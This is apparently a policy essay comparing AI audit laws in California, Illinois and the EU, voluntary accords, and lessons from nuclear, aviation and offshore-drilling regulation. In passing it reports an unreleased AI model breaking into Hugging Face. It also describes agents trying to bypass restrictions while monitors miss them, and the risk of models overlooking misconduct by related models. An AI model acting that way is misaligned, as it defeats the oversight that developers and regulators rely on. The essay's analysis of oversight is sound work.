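No developer has to hire an IVO, and the main incentive to do so is protection in court. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit done under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Earlier versions of the bill offered much stronger protection. The first would have given developers a defence against liability if an approved body had certified the model, and the next would have given them a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both, which partly addresses Weil's complaint that certificates would shield developers from lawsuits but also gives developers less reason to seek an audit. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the meaning of the final wording is unclear,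 and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

An earlier version of the bill would also have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, but the final one gives the work to an existing agency whose secretary the governor appoints. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records seven votes against the bill in the state Senate in January and none in August. The smaller bill may have been easier to support, but the Hugging Face break-in, which happened between the two votes, may also have reduced opposition.

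AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work or auditing a company if they have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. During an audit, nobody conducting it may seek or accept a job with the audited company. An earlier version would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban, so auditors can accept an offer once the audit ends.

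The rule on business relationships could affect Accenture, which supplies Anthropic's embedded evaluators and also runs a joint business group with the company. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to the evaluators' work, because the law covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model could help design a pathogen examines the model itself, so it might fall outside that definition.

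Neither law gives auditors a right to see anything. An auditor must list material gaps in the evidence and access it received, which resembles Apollo's right to say what it could not assess at OpenAI. But under AB 1405 the auditor only has to give its report to the company it audited. If a developer withheld its training records, the auditor would have to report this, but the developer might be the only one to read it. The agency can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules, but neither law requires developers to fix the faults auditors find.

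On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that brought the timetable forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029.

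### What California may do next

The September order also asked four experts to recommend stronger laws within two months. One was Hadfield, who had publicly argued for licensed private verifiers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies, and independent bodies would check the companies throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

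According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Under the 2026 laws, an IVO must report annually to the state on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to include its findings about any developer.

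The group also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, instead of letting AI companies hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would be close to the arrangement that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest, and it goes further than the market of verifiers that Freedman and Hadfield had defended. Of all the group's ideas, this one would do the most to make auditors independent, but the group did not recommend it outright.

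Companies would still pay the auditors. The group proposed a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. A percentage surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a cursory one, so a flat levy on developers would be a better way to raise the money.

The most far-reaching proposal would let officials order a developer to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer would have to obey at once but could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers would also have to show that they could shut their models down.

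CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down promptly. His 2026 order instead sets up a panel to study creating a "kill switch". CalMatters reports that many expect him to run for president, so he has a reason to contrast California with Washington.

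The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks their chances are good because the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, supports stricter rules and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. But Wiblin is campaigning for the plan, and legislators have weakened such proposals before. The backers of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to try to satisfy opponents.

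### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first state to require frontier AI developers to undergo outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

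Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are published plans that explain how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must describe whether the developer complied and make recommendations. Unlike California's 2026 laws, the act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

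The audit's main limit is that developers write their own frameworks. The act lists subjects a framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the risks from using models internally, but it leaves developers a lot of freedom over what to promise. If one developer promises to test its monitors every week and another promises to review them "as appropriate", an auditor could fail the first for missing a few weeks and pass the second even if it had never tested its monitors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA's independent authority to own the technical standards partly to prevent this.

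Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first penalty is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that must be audited, which earns about $1.4 million a day. The published finding could cost the company more than the fine if customers or insurers read it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to the Illinois law but does not include its audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the same of California's SB 53. Under the New York and California laws, developers report on their own safety practices, and state officials can act on the reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as part of a wider shift from disclosure to outside verification.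 Virginia may also move toward outside verification. Its legislature told a state commission to recommend how to license auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lets a public body, the European Commission, examine and restrict general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not give it enough information, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU market. It can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

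If the Commission finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, about a hundred times the Illinois maximum.

The Commission will not evaluate most models itself, so routine checks depend largely on a Code of Practice it published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to help show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, and they choose the evaluators themselves.

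The code allows exceptions, for example if a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. That is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also find none because it started looking late or offered poor terms. The Commission would have to examine the search to tell the difference.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and also supports the development and use of AI in Europe. An official who restricts a European company's model could damage a company that colleagues in the same office are trying to help. The US offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had a similar conflict. The AI Office's is probably milder, since the most capable models come mainly from American companies, but this may expose the Commission to pressure from Washington instead.

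The act's duties apply mainly to models that developers put on the EU market. It is doubtful that they cover models a company uses only internally, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. The Illinois law does require large developers to send the state government summaries of the risks from internal use.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports that it covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI linked its November agreements with evaluators to the accord, so the accord has given at least one company a reason to admit evaluators. But a company that dropped its auditor would only have to explain itself to the public and to the President, who has rejected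 calls for new regulation.

A federal law that goes further looks unlikely soon. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that in September no federal law even required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Wiblin thinks Congress does not yet have the votes to overcome a presidential veto of strict rules. He also doubts the new Congress would replace California's rules with much weaker ones, because voters have turned against AI. He considers a court challenge the bigger danger to California's rules.

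### Who controls the checker

The following table compares the instruments whose terms are specific enough to compare.

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who receives the findings | What can follow a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | The developer | Nothing automatic | Criteria for IVOs by May 2027 |
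| California's November proposals | Possibly the state | Developers | Sufficient access to models | State regulators, without redactions | Shutdown in an emergency | Needs legislation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Access under rules in the act | The developer, with rules on publication | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside audit required | – | – | State officials receive the developer's own reports | Civil penalties | January 2027 |
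| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The model, source code and documents | The Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or fines | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | Enough to do the evaluation | The developer, which reports to the Commission | The Commission can use its powers under the AI Act | Since August 2025 |

Among the laws in force, only the EU's AI Act separates the overseer from the developer as Japan separated its nuclear regulator from the power companies. California's proposals might do so if the state assigned the auditors. The laws passed in California and Illinois let developers choose their auditors. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, while California sets standards for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. An auditor who checked compliance only with the Illinois law would probably not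 have to register in California, because AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with California's own law.

The White House accord consists entirely of voluntary promises. Signing the EU's code is also voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and can face questions from the Commission.

Suppose an auditor finds in March that a developer's monitors miss most attempts by its AI agents to bypass their restrictions, and the developer plans to release the model in April. Under California's 2026 laws, the auditor would describe the fault and suggest a remedy, but the developer could still release the model. In Illinois, the attorney general might seek a penalty, but only if the fault violated the act or the developer's own framework. In Europe, the Commission could ask the developer to fix the monitors before release if it learned of the fault in time.

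California's proposed shutdown power might not help in this case, since a weak monitor is not an imminent catastrophe. The state would also need a more modest power, such as the right to delay a release until the developer meets a specific standard. Japan's nuclear regulator has relied mostly on this kind of power, keeping reactors shut until their operators meet its requirements.

### Objections from both directions

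Critics of the present laws worry that the largest companies will shape their own oversight. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups on its standards that include engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose one another's weak arguments, but they all benefit from cheap audits, and large companies can most easily spare the engineers. The agency must also include AI safety experts, which helps if they have the time and money to attend.

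Auditors depend on the same few companies for work and access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and that it used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An IVO that investigated a developer with the developer's own model would have to check that the model was not overlooking misconduct by related models.

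The agency could revoke the status of an IVO that slanted its reports, but under AB 1405, those reports go to the developer. Requiring auditors to give the agency an unredacted copy would be a small change and should raise *r* in the earlier *d × r × a* model. The November recommendations include this requirement.

Industry's main objection is cost. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned in 2025 that AI audits were expensive and that the auditing industry was still developing. The METR investigation gives a rough idea of the expense, though it was an inquiry into a major incident rather than a routine audit. Its $400,000 of credits would be 0.08 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 8 per cent for one earning $5 million.

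Illinois deals with this by exempting smaller companies from audits. California does not require audits, but its rule on lawsuits could still favour large developers. If a startup and a large developer caused similar harm, the large one could show the court an audit that the startup could not afford. Exempting small companies also carries a risk, since a startup could build a dangerous model before it earned much revenue.

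Another objection is that the tests are not reliable enough to be required by law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A required audit could give the public false confidence or write a poor test into law. This is a good reason to let regulators revise the standards often, as SB 813 does, but a weaker reason to delay requiring audits, because some useful checks do not depend on measuring a model's hidden tendencies. For example, an auditor can read a company's logs to find out whether it monitored a training run.

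The proposed shutdown order can be criticized for giving officials too much power or too little. A mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that relied on the model, and officials would have to judge the evidence within hours. Temporary orders, court review and the duty to use the mildest effective measure reduce that danger. An agency that holds only an extreme power may hesitate to use it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Davis-Besse. Smaller powers, such as ordering a company to restore a monitor or pause a single training run, would be easier to use early.

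## How AI oversight proposals argue from past disasters

AI has little accident history of its own, so people who design oversight for it borrow from older industries. A RAND report that compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering notes that people already use analogies to justify ways of governing AI.

Some of these arguments rely only on similarity: aviation is dangerous and has a strong regulator, AI is dangerous too, so AI should have a similar regulator. Others depend on what caused an earlier arrangement to work or fail, and whether the same cause is present in AI. For example, an auditor who earns most of its income from one client has a reason to please that client, whether the client sells energy or AI models.

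Most proposals draw on the same few industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers studying the NRC and the FAA, the US nuclear and aviation regulators, as possible blueprints, and nuclear law as a model for deciding who pays after an AI catastrophe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on clinical research and civil aviation, but concedes that both are imperfect guides because AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. The paper therefore treats the borrowed practices, such as mandatory disclosure, as interventions to test in a simulation.

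### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed use of precedents. In their appendix, they draw lessons from food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing, in which experts attack a computer system with its owner's permission. They take from finance the idea that auditors should state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and apply it to AI companies through four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

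| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can catch | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
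| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

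Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even a $600,000 audit would cost only 0.12 per cent of the $500 million revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will require to have one. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

The top level, AAL-4, draws more on arms control than on accounting. It is meant to produce evidence that a government would accept from a rival, for example if the United States and China agreed on safety standards. But arms inspectors count missiles and measure uranium, which are easier to observe than a training run, so AAL-4 depends more on new technology than on precedent.

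The scale also applies to the embedded evaluators of 2026. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, since it lasts months and includes interviews and internal records. It cannot reach AAL-3 while Anthropic withholds the model's architecture. Apollo Research sees similar records at OpenAI, but it studies only one kind of risk and may interview only approved staff.

The falsified earthquake data at Japan's Hamaoka plant would be a good test of the levels, though Brundage and colleagues do not use it. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. Repeating Chubu Electric's selection of seismic waves would probably have exposed the bias that Japan's regulator missed for years. But auditors at this level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and Chubu Electric rewrote 69 data sets after the hearings began. To catch that, auditors would need records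 that the company could not alter later, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-3 and above. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) raises the same issue about the proposed FRONTIER Act, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

### What Boeing, Enron and thalidomide support

Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts for the 737 MAX. That figure is for Boeing's work in general in 2018, and the share for the MAX was 87 per cent.

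The correction barely weakens Brundage and colleagues' conclusion that certifying your own product creates a dangerous conflict of interest. But some Boeing staff had noticed trouble with the flight control software, and the FAA did not hear about it from them. Protected ways for insiders to report problems might have helped as much as outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues include protection from retaliation among their lessons, but they use the Boeing case mainly to argue for independent third parties.

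They also conclude that government agencies struggle to pay for expertise, so private firms should do most AI auditing under public supervision. Stein and colleagues look at aviation and recommend nearly the reverse for the most sensitive tests, with public bodies taking part directly. The MAX case does not settle this disagreement. An understaffed public agency failed to supervise private checkers properly, which is a warning about any scheme that relies on the same arrangement. Auditors who did not work for the manufacturer would probably report more honestly, but the supervising agency could still be too weak to notice bad audits.

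Stein and colleagues first ask how critical an audit is, then who has or could build the capacity to do it, and then which auditors suit it. They judge how critical an audit is partly by rough measures, such as the length of the relevant international standards, which they use to indicate how uncertain the risks are.

Their comparison of nine industries shows what governments do. To turn it into advice, they assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that oversight works well when the type of overseer suits the industry's conditions. MMS, the old US offshore regulator, is an awkward case for that assumption. Offshore drilling was hazardous and technically difficult, and a public body inspected it. The overseer seemed to suit the industry, yet oversight failed. They could fairly answer that MMS lacked staff and skills, which they also consider essential. If so, capacity may matter more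 than whether the auditor is public or private.

Brundage and colleagues have a stronger argument when they cite Enron, because the mechanism is clear. The energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit put both fees at risk. In an experiment in Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more honestly after researchers changed who chose and paid them and began checking their work. A firm that evaluated an AI developer while also selling it other services would have a similar conflict of interest.

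The Enron precedent gives less support to the proposed remedy, a body that would audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the board's inspections have repeatedly found careless or box-ticking audits, and that auditors still depend on their clients. The board's future is also insecure. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the Senate dropped the provision.

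The drug examples that Brundage and colleagues use support a government agency with the power to keep a product off the market, which is different from the measure they propose. They cite the 1937 sulfanilamide disaster, which killed more than 100 people, and the birth defects caused by thalidomide around 1960 as cases where outside oversight arrived only after serious harm. That oversight came from an agency that could block a drug. American families largely escaped thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence instead of approving it. In the *d × r × a* model from earlier, her power raised *a*, the chance that an honest report changes the decision. AI auditors without such a power would need a buyer, insurer or regulator to act on what they found. Brundage and colleagues want government purchasing rules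 and insurance to create some of that pressure, and they leave open the possibility of a legal duty to be audited.

### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that fixed standards for AI go out of date too quickly. Within about a year, ChatGPT switched underlying models and gained the ability to handle images, so an audit standard written for the original product would have missed much of what the later one could do. They therefore want a permanent board to maintain audit standards. They also want auditors to examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished model, because tampering with training data, for instance, may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

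Those arguments rest on mechanism and are persuasive without any precedent. The historical argument is weaker. Manheim and colleagues point out that nuclear energy, aviation, accounting and medicines all have an independent body that maintains public standards. But governments create such bodies for nearly every large industry, so finding them in well-run industries is weak evidence that they help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of safe industries would have one if these bodies helped, and 90 per cent would have one even if they did nothing. Finding one in all four industries would then raise the probability that they help from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent.

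They also cite a 1974 source on crewed spaceflight to show that dangerous industries give junior staff the power to stop work. NASA later lost two shuttles. After the second loss, it told the Columbia board that any employee could halt an operation, but the board found that this was not how the agency worked in practice. An organisation's claim that junior staff can stop work is therefore weak evidence that they do.

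The record of offshore drilling, which they do not discuss, supports their proposal better. After Deepwater Horizon, the US regulator adopted a safety practice written by the industry. An independent board with engineers on its staff could have compared that practice with the rules in Norway or Britain.

### Self-policing after Three Mile Island

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) take a more favourable view of companies checking one another in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that industry groups were central to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and draw four lessons from each industry. From these they derive five recommendations for AI consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded, and two for national regulators. They support their argument with incident statistics and case histories as well as similarities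 between these industries and AI.

The best-known group in nuclear power is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It poses a challenge to the case for separation because the operators own and fund their overseer. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). It monitors plants' performance, organises peer reviews and accredits training, according to its *member services* page.

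In a peer review, a team that includes engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watching and questioning staff and comparing what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a rating, which it keeps from the public but lets the chief executives of other utilities learn. The reviewers know the machinery as well as the plant's staff do, so *d*, the chance of finding a flaw, should be high. They also have some reason to be frank, because an accident at a badly run plant would damage every other owner.

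*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the pressures on plant owners to follow INPO's advice. They care about their peers' opinion, and INPO's inspections inform the premiums they pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own. The NRC can also revoke their licences.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good example of how much the regulator mattered, because peer pressure from INPO worked far better once the NRC had shut the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. The NRC acted in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility a damning letter, and the utility's two top executives left soon afterwards.

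American reactors very likely became safer after 1979. By the end of that year they had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, with one partial meltdown, and they have run for roughly 4,600 since without another. At the earlier rate, there would have been about nine more such accidents. A single accident is a poor guide to the true rate, but even if the risk had been only a fifth as high and had never changed, the chance of no accident since would be about 16 per cent. This is better evidence of improvement than the absence of a second Deepwater Horizon, because the reactors have run for so long.

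But it does not show how much credit INPO deserves. After the accident the NRC also tightened its rules, operators improved their training and control rooms, and inspectors moved permanently to the plants. INPO had been visiting plants for more than 20 years when workers found the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid, and neither its reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

### Whether an AI industry could copy INPO

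American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so a plant manager could explain a maintenance method to another utility without losing a customer. AI developers compete for the same users, staff and investors, and a rival's engineers might learn something valuable from a peer review. Companies could still exchange accounts of accidents and near misses, which reveal less than training methods do. But each company gains from releasing a model first, and that gain may outweigh its share of any damage to the industry's reputation.

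One company's safety failure can also harm its competitors. In 2008 a Chinese baby formula producer sold milk contaminated with melamine, and Brundage and colleagues report that Chinese consumers distrusted domestic milk for at least a decade. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face helped produce political pressure on its competitors as well as on OpenAI. This gives careful developers a reason to police careless ones, but little power to do so.

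Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. Insurance can make a company careless, because somebody else pays for its mistakes, so he expects insurers to reduce harm only where their monitoring outweighs that carelessness. Under joint ownership, the companies would pay for one another's disasters and have a reason to watch one another. Trout thinks this arrangement will not come about without a law. He works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.

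NEIL is an inexact precedent for insuring AI developers. According to INPO's *our Partners* page, NEIL covers property damage, site cleanup and losses from interrupted electricity supply. These are mostly the plant owner's own losses, which the owner already wants to avoid. A developer whose model helped somebody attack a hospital might lose little property of its own, and the insurer would depend on courts to hold the developer liable for the harm to others.

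Even in nuclear power, the arrangement may not last in its present form. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, although every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. Start-ups need to move quickly and have no fleet of reactors to protect, so peer pressure affects them less. An AI consortium would face the same problem with new developers, especially those that release their models for anyone to download.

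The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, is also less independent than it was. President Trump has told it to speed up licensing and help the industry grow, and the Supreme Court has made its commissioners easier to dismiss. The NRC and INPO also work closely together. The title page of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) names both as its preparers. In this report, the United States explains to other countries how it meets its treaty duties. INPO knows a lot that belongs in it, but as an industry body it is poorly placed to judge whether the regulator is separate from the industry.

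The Oil Spill Commission recommended that the offshore oil industry create a private safety institute modelled on INPO, which does not lobby. The industry instead put its new safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group. An AI consortium that both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation would have the same conflict of interest from the start.

### Cases that the proposals rarely use

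Brundage and colleagues' six fields and the nine regimes studied by Stein and colleagues both leave out spaceflight, offshore drilling and Japan's reactors. Stein and colleagues cover the cybersecurity of nuclear plants but not reactor safety. One reason for the omissions may be that both groups are writing about auditors, whereas NASA, the US Interior Department and Japan reorganised public bodies. Boeing and Enron are also simple examples of what happens without independence, while for the omitted cases there are records of what happened after governments or agencies tried to create it.

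The first lesson to add from the offshore case is that dividing work among organizations makes coordination harder. Interior's planners counted 49 points at which leasing and safety staff depended on one another. Brundage and colleagues propose that firms with different skills form teams to audit AI companies, but six firms that all need to talk to one another must maintain 15 links. Putting one firm in charge reduces this to five, and Brundage and colleagues do recommend a lead auditor. The audit then depends on that firm noticing which specialist needs to know what, and the FAA's offices failed at this with the 737 MAX.

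Before a government divides its own AI work, it would be worth counting what a new agency would have to rebuild. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business. An independent testing agency would remove that conflict of interest, but it would need to rebuild the centre's arrangements for secure computing and access to models.

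The offshore and NASA cases also show how easily a reform can be undone. Interior reversed its split after less than 15 years, and NASA began replacing its warrant holders within about a year. Proposals for AI cover how to set up an overseer in much more detail than how to keep it. Manheim and colleagues want a board that can revise standards quickly, but an administration or companies with a pending release could press such a board to weaken them quickly too. A possible compromise would let the board tighten a standard immediately but require it to publish its reasons and wait some months before loosening one.

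The Columbia disaster would strengthen one of Brundage and colleagues' best arguments. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor might approve the public version of a model while employees use a version with fewer safeguards. NASA's contractor made this kind of error when it analysed the shuttle one subsystem at a time, even though foam from the fuel tank endangered the wing. In both cases, a hazard that arises between two parts does not appear in a separate report on either.

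If auditors check an AI developer only against its own promises, the developer could pass more audits by promising less, much as NASA's shuttle managers rewrote requirements to avoid waivers. Brundage and colleagues see this danger and want auditors to apply outside standards as well, but few detailed standards for AI exist yet.

Fukushima is relevant to the proposals that rely on liability. Some lawyers want AI developers to face rules like those for nuclear operators, which make one company responsible for an accident and require it to carry insurance. Others look to aviation software, cybersecurity and health care for ways to make developers document their safety work, so that a court can determine who was at fault after an accident.

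The threat of paying for an accident is less dependable. Japanese law made TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, liable without limit for nuclear damage and required cover of 120 billion yen for the plant. TEPCO still did not build a higher seawall after its engineers' 2008 tsunami estimate. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times the required cover, and the company survived because the state set up a fund to support it. An AI company that expected to go bankrupt or be rescued in a catastrophe would have a similarly weak reason to prepare for one. This is a good argument for Trout's proposal of compulsory insurance with close monitoring of the insured, but the cover would have to be far larger than TEPCO's to make much difference in the worst cases.

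## Separating oversight before a disaster

NASA, the US Interior Department and Japan separated safety staff from operators or promoters only after accidents had killed people or forced towns to evacuate. Governments have occasionally done this before a disaster, though rarely out of foresight alone.

### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term focusing event for something that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it more strictly, as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Birkland compared how Congress responded to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress usually discussed the issue after a disaster, but the law often stayed the same unless an organised group already had a remedy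 to offer. Seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for their proposals, while few advocates did the same after hurricanes.

Some laws that seem to respond to a disaster were largely written before it. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for roughly 15 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 without a dissenting vote. The bill that became the US drug safety law of 1938 had been stuck in Congress since 1933, until the sulfanilamide poisonings revived it.

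A law drafted before a disaster can fit it badly. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959 mainly because of high prices. After the birth defects caused by thalidomide became news in 1962, Congress passed a much-changed version of his bill. The law is best known for requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs work, but the problem with thalidomide, an effective sedative, was that it was unsafe.

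### Three reforms without a fresh disaster

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and for years its decisions had given critics of this double role reasons to object. In 1956 it let a group of companies start building a reactor near Detroit, although its own expert panel doubted that enough was known to show the design was safe. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own specialists questioned its standards for emergency cooling.

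Energy policy also drove the reform. After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, President Nixon wanted one agency to research all kinds of energy and another to concentrate on reactors, presumably to speed up licensing. Congress split the AEC in October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January with much of the old regulatory staff.

The split did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island four years later. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found traces of the AEC's promotional attitude in the NRC. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they noticed their mistake in time. The NRC knew of the incident, but its lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when they made the same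 mistake. Separation had removed a conflict of interest but had not ensured that such warnings reached operators. A presidential order and a Supreme Court ruling have weakened the NRC's independence since 2025.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Congress created it in 1967 alongside the new Department of Transportation, which funded it and gave it administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which the board often had to criticise. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The board recommended changes to the aircraft, but the FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the door instead of ordering the fix. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and 346 people died.

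At the end of that year, Congress passed the act that took the NTSB out of the department. The act is therefore an imperfect example of reform before a disaster, though the objection to housing an investigator in a department it may have to criticise did not depend on the crash.

The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must respond to them within 90 days, and recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of them. Some took a very long time to adopt. The board first urged automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969, and Congress required it in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. The board's members have fixed terms, but in May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, who challenged his dismissal in court.

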